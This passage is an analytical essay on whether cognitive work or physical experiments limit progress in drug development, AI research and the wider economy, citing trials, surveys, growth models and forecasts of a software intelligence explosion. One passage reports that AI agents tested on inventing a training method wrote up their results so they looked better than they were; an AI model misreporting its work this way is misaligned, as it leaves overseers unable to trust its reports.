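| First trial in people, for safety | 18 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Second trial, for signs of benefit | 30 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 4 |
| Large final trial | 30 | 2 | 0 | 25 | 3 |
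| Application and approval | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 156 | 25 | 49 | 60 | 22 |

If all the thinking took no time, the medicine would arrive after 131 months instead of 156, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. If thinking took up twice the assumed share of the time, the speed-up would still be only about 1.5 times.

Better thinking could save more time indirectly, by producing medicines that work better. The number of patients a trial needs depends roughly on

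patients needed ∝ (variation between patients / effect of the medicine)²

so a medicine with twice the effect needs a quarter of the patients. Suppose that finding volunteers takes 16 of the 25 patient months in the final trial. At the same rate of recruitment, it would now take four. The saving of 12 months is about half of what instant thinking would save across the whole project.

About nine in ten medicines that enter human trials fail. If better thinking about which targets to pursue raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same laboratories and hospitals would produce twice as many medicines. Medicine as a whole would advance much faster, even though each drug would take just as long to arrive.

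### Vaccines designed in two days

Moderna's mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 shows the same imbalance in an extreme form. Scientists in China published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the vaccine's design two days later. The first volunteer received it on 16 March. The large trial started on 27 July, and US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the genome was published. Design took 0.6% of that time, so designing the vaccine instantly would have brought it forward by two days.

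The design took so little time because researchers had done most of the thinking before the pandemic. They had spent years learning how to keep mRNA from provoking the immune system, how to get it into cells, and how to hold the spike protein of a related virus in the right shape. The 342 days don't include those years, which faster minds might have shortened.

The large trial had about 30,000 volunteers, and half of them received a placebo. Researchers had to wait for people to catch the virus in their ordinary lives. By the main analysis, 196 had fallen ill, 185 of them in the placebo group. Twice as many volunteers would have produced that number of cases in about half the time, so more money and staff could have shortened this wait. They couldn't have shortened the 28 days between the two doses, or the roughly two weeks the body needs to build protection after the second.

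Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months, instead of the nine they took after the first injection. Each volunteer needed six weeks to be fully protected under the vaccines' dosing schedule, so two months would have left less than three weeks to see whether the vaccines worked. Regulators would have had to accept a different kind of evidence, such as antibody levels or results from a trial that deliberately infected volunteers.

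### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's remark about vaccines is part of a wider argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) about what would limit a very capable AI. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Like Kelly, he thinks that cells and animals would limit these models, and that missing data would too. He also names as limits systems too chaotic for anyone to predict, and human laws and habits that a well-behaved AI would respect.

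Amodei still expects progress in biology to become at least ten times faster. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or changing living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, sometimes with little money and years after they became possible. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work on them at once. Amodei concludes that skill is scarcer than laboratory time. His evidence is suggestive, but researchers who have made one major discovery also attract more money and better students, which would help them make another.

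He forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Since 1,000 years of progress in ten is the same rate as 100 in one, his scepticism can't be about speed alone. He thinks that some experiments have to follow one another and that each takes a minimum time. A huge number of projects could each go through several rounds of experiments in ten years, but many couldn't finish the first round in one.

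For medicines, the forecast depends on making that minimum much shorter. If approval still took 131 months after a medicine's target was known, no target discovered after the AI arrived would lead to an approved medicine within ten years. Amodei assumes a few attempts at about one year per drug, since trials go faster when a drug works very well. The COVID-19 vaccines took about a year, but they had a clear target, plenty of infected people and governments willing to pay almost anything. A drug that slows dementia over five years would lack the first two advantages.

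A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion, thinks Amodei is too cautious, and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks would remain if far more intellectual labour went into them than civilisation has ever spent. This is a fair point about delays that people have hardly tried to remove, but it is weaker for the time a patient takes to relapse.

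The 5 to 10 years start only when such an AI exists, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026. At an Anthropic event on 30 June 2026, he said he didn't expect the compression to happen within two years but that it might come in a decade, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«كلود للبحث العلمي» نموذج مطور لتسريع الأبحاث الطبية واكتشاف الأدوية*. That is compatible with his forecast if that period is only now starting. By late 2026 AI had clearly reached his standard in mathematics, but biology had not sped up comparably, so the forecast remains untested.

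### What laboratories report

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, or about 15% of a 45-hour week, and they put most of that time back into research. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu's finding that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving checking what the AI produced, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

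About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, such as experiments or data collection. Their stocks of untested hypotheses had grown in 41% of cases and shrunk in about 25%. A laboratory that generates ten ideas a month and tests all ten has no backlog. If AI raises the number of ideas to fifteen a month but the laboratory can still test only ten, it will have 60 untested ideas after a year.

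It would benefit only by choosing a better ten. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which could offset some of the benefit. The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, and because it recruited them through online panels, it may overrepresent enthusiastic AI users. It is decent evidence that experiments are holding many scientists back, but weak evidence of how much faster their research has become.

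Scientists also use AI mainly for work away from the bench. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders. In that survey, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reports, and 1% saw it in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living material.

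Automated laboratories are the most direct attempt to speed up experiments. Ginkgo Bioworks opened a service in March 2026 that lets a scientist describe an experiment in plain language, get a price immediately and have Ginkgo's machines carry it out. Parallel Bio is building a laboratory where robots handle liquids and collect data around the clock. A robot that never stops works about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. This helps most when an experiment is delayed because no one is free to run it, but cells that divide once a day still need ten days to divide ten times.

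James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that such laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. The laboratories can also be extremely expensive. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), experiments have confirmed only a few AI discoveries so far.

AI has saved time in drug development mainly before the trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. The company took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for safety testing, compared with 54 months in the table above. With everything else unchanged, this would shorten the whole timeline from 13 years to 10. The saving is larger than the 15 months of thinking in those stages, so the laboratory work must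 have become shorter too.

The trials then took as long as trials usually do. In 2025, about six years after the project began, the company published results from a 12-week trial of 71 patients. Those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small, and only a larger, longer trial can show whether the drug keeps working. Hall wrote in September 2026 that drug discovery had not sped up nearly as much as mathematics.

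### Which delays come from nature

Only some of the 131 months that remain after removing thinking time are biologically necessary. If a third of the laboratory time and half of the patient time are spent waiting for cells, animals and people to respond, that waiting takes about 46 months. The other 85 would go to delays such as finding volunteers, waiting for equipment and getting permission. A project with none of those delays would take just under four years.

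Some of these other delays are easy for AI to remove. In a second test that Anthropic describes, Claude used a laboratory's raw files to analyse a chemical sample in under 25 minutes. The laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement, although its records show only about two minutes of hands-on work for each spectrum of one type. Nearly all of the four days was spent waiting, because the chemists had other work to do.

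Delays caused by equipment take longer to remove, since someone has to build a better machine. The Human Genome Project, which Yudkowsky and Soares's website also uses as an example, finished in 13 years instead of the planned 15, and most of the sequence came in the last two years, after methods and equipment had improved. This was a modest gain for the project itself, but the machines kept improving, and the cost of reading a genome has since fallen by several orders of magnitude. Faster minds might have designed those machines earlier, and every later project would have benefited.

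Rules are harder to classify. An AI can draft a trial plan in an hour, but if a hospital's ethics committee meets once a month, the volunteers still have to wait. The committee could easily meet more often. Other rules exist because of biology. Before authorising the COVID-19 vaccines, US regulators wanted at least half of the volunteers to be two months past their last dose, partly because serious side effects of vaccines have usually appeared within six weeks. Removing the rule would have saved time without making side effects appear any sooner.

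## Thinking and computing power as inputs to AI research

Experiments in AI research are computer programs, so they don't involve cell cultures or patients. To test a proposed improvement to a training method, researchers typically train one model with the change and one without it, then compare the scores. A large test can still take weeks, but researchers know how many chips it used and for how long.

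Thinking is also easier to track in AI research than in biology. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic estimates that since August 2026 Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development and taken part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

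Economists study AI research mainly because its results can speed up the research itself. In a software intelligence explosion, AI would keep improving its own software at an accelerating pace while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. This might stall for lack of research compute, which is the computing power used to run experiments rather than AI researchers. Whether it stalls depends largely on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

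### When more thinking is enough

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, start from the idea production function, with A as the quality of a company's algorithms. Research effort S combines thinking, C, with research compute, K:

S = [α C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α) K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula reduces to C^α K^(1−α), the form Davidson and Houlden use. If α is 0.5 and research compute stays fixed, a thousandfold increase in thinking multiplies research effort by about 270 when σ is 2, by about 32 when σ is 1, and by just under 2 when σ is 0.5. The σ = 0.5 case is Amdahl's law with α in place of the share of time spent thinking.

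Whitfill and Wu then imagine an AI that can do everything a human researcher does. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it, so the amount of thinking grows in proportion to A. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on σ. The last column of the table uses λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the values implied by Davidson and Houlden's median estimates.

| Elasticity | Research effort as thinking grows | Condition for an explosion | Example |
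|---|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | Eventually rises in proportion to thinking | λ > β | Yes, 0.6 > 0.25 |
| σ = 1 | Rises as thinking to the power α | αλ > β | Just, 0.3 > 0.25 |
| σ below 1 | Approaches a ceiling | β < 0 | No |

If σ is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually stops research effort from growing, while ideas keep getting harder to find. Progress could accelerate only if ideas got easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced explosive progress without AI.

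### What four companies' spending reveals

The price of computing has fallen a great deal relative to wages, and companies' responses contain information about σ. If a company always chooses the cheapest mix of staff and chips for its research, then

ln(research compute per employee) = σ ln(wage / price of computing) + constant

If computing gets ten times cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using ten times as much of it per employee, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor (σ) is 1. If they respond more strongly, σ is above 1, and chips and people can easily replace each other.

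Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power, at 2.58. At that value, if computing became ten times cheaper, companies would use about 380 times as much of it per employee. The two would be good substitutes, and a software intelligence explosion would be possible.

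But researchers may need to test an idea on a model nearly as large as the company's best one, and such models have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated a version that replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

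The answer reverses because chip-hours became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If computing gets ten times cheaper but the largest models come to need a thousand times as much of it, an hour on a chip costs a tenth as much and a frontier experiment costs a hundred times as much. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. Measured in chip-hours, they bought far more of something that had become cheap, as people do when it can replace something else. Measured in frontier experiments, they spent more on something that had become expensive, as people do when they can't manage without it.

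Neither estimate is reliable. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate based on it could be badly wrong. It also has the odd implication that, if people couldn't replace experiments at all, most of the staff these companies hired over the decade would have added nothing.

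The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, it fell to 1.49, with too much uncertainty to rule out 1. When they calculated the price of computing differently, it fell to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of 1, the threshold that determines whether an explosion is possible.

If σ is slightly below 1, an explosion in the strict sense would be impossible, but AI could still improve very quickly for a while. With σ at 0.89 and α at 0.5, a thousandfold increase in thinking would multiply research effort about 16-fold, and no increase in thinking could multiply it more than about 300-fold.

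Better thinking could also reduce the computing power each useful experiment needs. If researchers could reliably predict how an idea would work in a large model from a test a thousandth of the size, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu treat this ability as fixed. If AI researchers kept getting better at it, thinking would substitute for computing power even in the version based on frontier experiments.

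### A forecast of full automation

Davidson and Houlden consider a scenario in which AI does all of an AI company's research, with thirty copies of each researcher working at thirty times human speed. They forecast a probability of about 60% that software improvements alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that they would compress more than ten.

The forecast has three main parameters:

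- Software progress immediately becomes between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8.
- The return to software research, r, is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It equals αλ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.
- Software can become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient before it reaches its limits. This is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

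By one estimate, software has recently doubled in efficiency about every three months. An eightfold speed-up would cut this to about 11 days. With the median values, each further doubling would take about 3% less time than the one before, until approaching limits slowed progress.

The initial jump in the speed of software progress seems to determine most of the result. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so three years of overall progress in one year requires software to advance six times as fast as before. They assume the initial jump is between 2-fold and 32-fold, with equal probability for each doubling in that range (2 to 4, 4 to 8, and so on). This gives a probability of about 60% that the jump exceeds sixfold. Ten years of progress in one requires a twentyfold speed-up, and an initial jump that large has a probability of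 about 17%. These figures almost match the final forecasts, so acceleration in some simulations appears to roughly offset fading in others.

The evidence for the size of the jump is mostly opinion. In one survey, AI researchers estimated that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by 40%. Davidson and Houlden's equation, with α at 0.5, gives a slowdown of 68%. The survey result suggests that computing power matters less than the equation implies, at least for changes of that size.

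The median r of 1.2 is uncertain as well. The estimate starts from a study of computer vision, in which efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. Davidson and Houlden raise this to about 4, because better software also makes models more capable, then lower it to 1.2, partly because experiments and hardware would not be growing. One of the upward adjustments doubles the estimate. Without it, r would be about 0.6, and progress would slow after the initial jump. They say that readers shouldn't trust the exact numbers.

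### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about almost the same scenario. The main difference was that computing power would keep growing at its recent rate. The interviewees thought AI progress might become 2 to 20 times faster. Most said the main limit would be the time it takes to run experiments, and one said researchers already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

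They also described ways to get more out of the same chips. AI researchers could watch every experiment, stop unpromising ones early, and avoid subtle mistakes, including well-run experiments that answer the wrong question. Some improvements, such as better prompts and specialised versions of existing models, need little computing power. Small experiments would speed up the most, because writing their code often takes longer than running it.

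The interviewees disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One argued that results are too noisy for even an excellent researcher to choose much better than people already do. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so an AI that could recognise them in advance would gain a lot. Small tests can also mislead. One interviewee said that training on human feedback works for GPT-3 but may not have improved its much smaller predecessors, so a researcher who tested it only on those might have abandoned it.

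Davidson and Houlden report that the five people interviewed estimated an overall speed-up of fivefold on average when asked for it directly, and fourteenfold when asked about each source of improvement separately. The two estimates should have been the same. The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents could do much of this work, and the interviewers chose people they already knew. The interviews are more useful as a list of possible bottlenecks than as a forecast.

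### More copies and more capable copies

In the models so far, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore distinguishes efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per unit of computing power on tasks it can already handle, and capability is the share of research tasks it can handle.

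An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster but still has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the same chips are divided among them and do no more work in total.

Tadepalli measures each kind of improvement by a return, which has to exceed 1. For efficiency, he divides its yearly growth by the yearly growth of research staff, which gives 0.92/0.86, or about 1.07. Each doubling of total research so far has therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the required doubling.

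Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon reported by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length, in hours of skilled human work, of the tasks that a model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After adjusting for the growth that came from more computing power, he puts the return for capability at 3.45.

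This figure is probably too optimistic, because at that rate one year would remove over 90% of the work people still do. Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research work in August 2026. Leading a project is a stricter standard than being able to do its parts, but METR's tasks also have clear goals, which makes them easier to automate than much of research.

When Tadepalli varied his inputs across their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of them. He warns that 49% is not a probability, because the data are too poor. The model leaves out experiments, so it uses computing power only to run AI researchers, not to test their ideas. A shortage of research compute would make an explosion less likely than in the simulations. But an explosion could be more likely if AI had better research judgement than any human, which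 the model counts only as a gain in efficiency, or if research were fully automated, which the model doesn't cover.

### Tests on real research questions

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test of whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite running experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The agents' write-ups made these results look better than they were. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are hard to compare.

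In July, for the study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most other tests use narrow tasks with easily checked answers, on which agents do much better.

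These agents could generate text quickly and had a fair amount of computing power, but they seem to have lacked judgement about which ideas to pursue and whether a result was good. If so, faster versions of the same models would have helped less than better models. But three research questions are too few to show how common the problem is, and an agent with ten times the budget might have found its mistakes by running more experiments.

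AI can also speed up research without completing a project alone. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree.

### One laboratory's speed-up

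METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

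Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the AI Futures Project, conclude that AI had made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. They reach this figure by starting from a total speedup of 1.9 times and attributing four-fifths of the increase to AI. In their AI 2027 scenario, they had imagined this much acceleration arriving five months later than it did. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

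The forecast relies heavily on a figure that outsiders can't check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, including its analysis of bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal, saying that publishing the causes could have shown other companies how to speed up. METR saw no sign of a serious shortage of ideas, computing power or data in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident. METR also notes that the index may overstate real progress because it covers easily checked tasks.

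Employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these quick answers in informal polls very weak evidence. Even if METR's figure of a 1.7-fold speed-up is accurate, progress could be approaching a ceiling, or researchers could be overestimating how much AI helps them. If α and σ are both 0.5, making thinking 12 times faster speeds up progress 1.8 times, and no further gain in thinking could push that past 2. If σ is 1 instead, a threefold gain in thinking is enough to speed up progress about 1.7 times, and a hundredfold gain would speed it up 10 times.

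In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. He adds that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders have usually overestimated such figures. Epoch AI had similarly estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

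Computing power still matters to AI research. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and Kaplan's figures for finished models don't include the computing power those experiments use. He calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But his account weakens one argument that it is a bottleneck. If the largest training runs stop growing, the computing power needed for each near-frontier experiment stops rising too, so any new research chips can be used to run more experiments.

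### How to tell the two shortages apart

The most direct test would change one input at a time. A company could give some research teams ten times as many AI agents, others ten times the research compute, and others both. The table shows how much research effort would increase if α were 0.5 and no effort were lost to duplication.

| Elasticity | Ten times the thinking | Ten times the research compute | Ten times both |
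|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| σ = 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| σ = 2 | 4.3 times | 4.3 times | 10 times |

If thinking were the scarcer input, teams given extra agents would gain more than teams given extra research compute. If teams given both gained much more than teams given only one, that would show that neither input can easily replace the other. The tests would have to include large models, since results from small ones may not carry over.

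A slowdown in the supply of chips would provide evidence about the relative importance of thinking and computing power without an experiment. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that growth in computing power also drives progress in algorithms. In their model, METR's time horizon grows in proportion to computing power, so slower growth in chips means slower progress. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate while research compute stopped growing, thinking would have to contribute more to that improvement than they assume.

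Companies could also report how long experiments wait for chips. Idle chips indicate a shortage of thinking if nobody has a good experiment to run on them, while a growing queue of promising experiments suggests a shortage of computing power. But a long queue is weak evidence that computing power is short, because AI can easily fill it with mediocre ideas. Researchers would need to run a random sample of the waiting experiments to find out how much the company was missing by not running them.

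As AI takes over more of the research, a company has to divide its chips between running AI researchers and testing their ideas. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to run each AI researcher. As algorithms improve, the company should devote a growing share of its chips to AI researchers if σ is above 1, and a growing share to experiments if σ is below 1, because it will then have more ideas than it can test. Anthropic has already published one breakdown of its research computing, in which safety work took up 6% during a week of July 2026. Regular figures on the split between AI researchers and experiments would provide more evidence about σ than the 27 observations now available.

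## Why tasks left to people hold back growth

The elasticity of substitution also matters outside AI companies. An economy runs on thousands of tasks, from designing a bridge to pouring its concrete. If AI does some of them almost for free, the effect on incomes depends on how well doing more of that work can make up for a shortage of the rest.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this problem. Charles Jones was the first economist to put a β above zero into the idea production function. In their model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within any one task, so firms use whichever is cheaper, but one task is hard to substitute for another. Jones and Tonetti set σ, now the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, so every task is a weak link that limits total output however well the other tasks are done. Economists also call this the O-ring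 theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### Three tasks, two of them free

Suppose a furniture company takes orders, builds tables and delivers them. It has 30 staff, ten on each task, and sells 100 tables a week. If software and robots took over the first two tasks at no cost, the ten drivers could still deliver only 100 tables a week.

That is the extreme case, with σ at zero. At 0.3 the company has a little room to make up for scarce drivers, for example by designing tables that pack flat, so that more fit in a van. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the amounts of each task compared with the start, then

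total output = [(x₁^(−7/3) + x₂^(−7/3) + x₃^(−7/3)) / 3]^(−3/7)

where −7/3 is (σ − 1)/σ. Because the power is negative, the first two terms shrink towards zero as ordering and building become abundant, and only the delivery term remains. Doubling the first two tasks raises output by 39%. Increasing them tenfold raises it by just under 60%, and making them infinite raises it by just over 60%.

The company could also retrain the other 20 staff as drivers. Deliveries would triple and sales would reach about 480 tables a week, but delivery would still limit sales.

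### What automation has done since 1950

Jones and Tonetti used their model to work out how much American productivity growth came from automation. On the day a firm replaces a worker with a machine, it gains almost nothing, because it switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. If machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the machine's productivity relative to the worker's roughly doubles in the 20 years after the switch.

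Their accounting equation is

productivity growth = growth common to all tasks + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

For private business from 1950 to 2023, this is roughly 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%. Machines' lead was at least 3 percentage points a year in all six sectors they studied, and 9.5 in computer manufacturing. People got better at their tasks slowly, if at all. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer than a graduate in 1950, and answer that the difference is probably small. (The productivity figures already exclude the effect of longer schooling.)

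Jones and Tonetti then imagined that firms could keep improving the machines they had in 1950 but could never give machines a new task. At least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Machines would have become so cheap at their old tasks that their share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvements would have added almost nothing. The calculation assumes that inventors would have kept improving those machines at the same rate, which Jones and Tonetti accept might not be true.

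These results require knowing which tasks firms had automated in each decade, and no such records exist. Jones and Tonetti therefore used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes reports. It first listed at least 100 essential tasks in each sector that people could do in principle and that were necessary both in 1950 and today. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at ten-year intervals. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They took over a little under 2% of the remaining tasks each year.

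Jones and Tonetti call this their "heroic measurement", and much depends on it. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. The published instructions for car manufacturing have the tool consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, so they do need checking.

| Assumption | Machines' lead over people, points a year | Growth lost by freezing tasks in 1950 |
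|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (their choice) | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 | not reported |

The figures are for private business, and each is a minimum. A loss of more than 100% means that productivity would have fallen. The last row is worrying because if ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the data no longer show that machines improved noticeably faster than people. Machines very likely did, given how much computers and tractors have improved, but the figure of 3 points depends heavily on one AI tool's estimates of past automation.

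### Cheap computers and free software

The computer industry is a good test of weak links, because no other input has become so cheap. According to an article by Jones, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Its user is not 100 million times more productive. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor computers changed that rate for long. Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without them.

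The share of business income that goes to computers rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a larger share on it as its price fell. They spent a smaller share, even though computers were taking on new work such as navigation and banking, which should have raised it. This is better evidence for a σ below 1 than anything in the ChatGPT data.

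In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones uses the same reasoning to ask what unlimited free software would do. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and his answer is that the country would be only about 2% richer. The formula behind this is

output after / output before = [1 / (1 − share)]^(σ/(1−σ))

where "share" is the part of GDP that now goes to the tasks that become free. Jones and Tonetti also apply it to all cognitive labour, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, which they put at about a third of GDP.

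| σ | Gain from free software | Gain from free cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% |
| 1 or more | unlimited | unlimited |

Jones's 2% assumes a σ of 0.5. At 0.3, the value used in the model, the gain is less than half as large. The gain from software is small at any plausible σ below 1, but the gain from cognitive labour ranges from about a decade of ordinary growth to more than a tripling of the economy, depending on σ.

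### Two simulations of the future

To look further ahead, Jones and Tonetti model automation that speeds up further automation. Part of the economy's output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines, and those machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Weak links therefore slow the discovery of ideas too, much as laboratory work and trials do in medicine.

In the first simulation, machines keep their historical lead of 3.6 points a year. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without the acceleration. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040. It becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

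In the slow simulation, the results look the same for about 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or only 97% of them. After that, growth explodes if machines can do every task and falls towards 0.5% a year if they can't. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at this 0.5% rate, which they chose by what they call introspection, to fit the low figures in their historical data.

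They also consider a case in between, where the tasks left to people shrink towards nothing but never quite disappear. Growth then explodes if

(λ/β) × (people's gain + machines' gain × capital share / labour share) > 1

Each "gain" is the percentage by which people or machines get better at their tasks when the stock of ideas grows by 1%. With λ at 1 and β at 3, the left side is 0.95 in the slow simulation and 2.06 in the fast one. The slow simulation is very close to the threshold, and lowering β to 2.8 would put it above. That would hardly change the next few decades, because growth speeds up very gradually near the threshold.

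The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers have changed between versions. An earlier version found that freezing automation in 1950 would have removed essentially all later productivity growth. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, reports that full automation led to infinite income in about two centuries. The slow start has changed less across revisions than the exact dates.

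### Objections to the forecast

People reorganise their work around a bottleneck. When cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did, banks opened more branches and had the remaining tellers spend more time advising customers. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* uses this case to argue that reorganisation and rising demand often occur together. The formula for free software and free cognitive labour does not account for such changes, because it holds the amount of every other task fixed. If everyone who now does cognitive work moved into the manual tasks and did them as well as the people already there, free cognitive labour would raise output by about 48% instead of 19%, with σ at 0.3.

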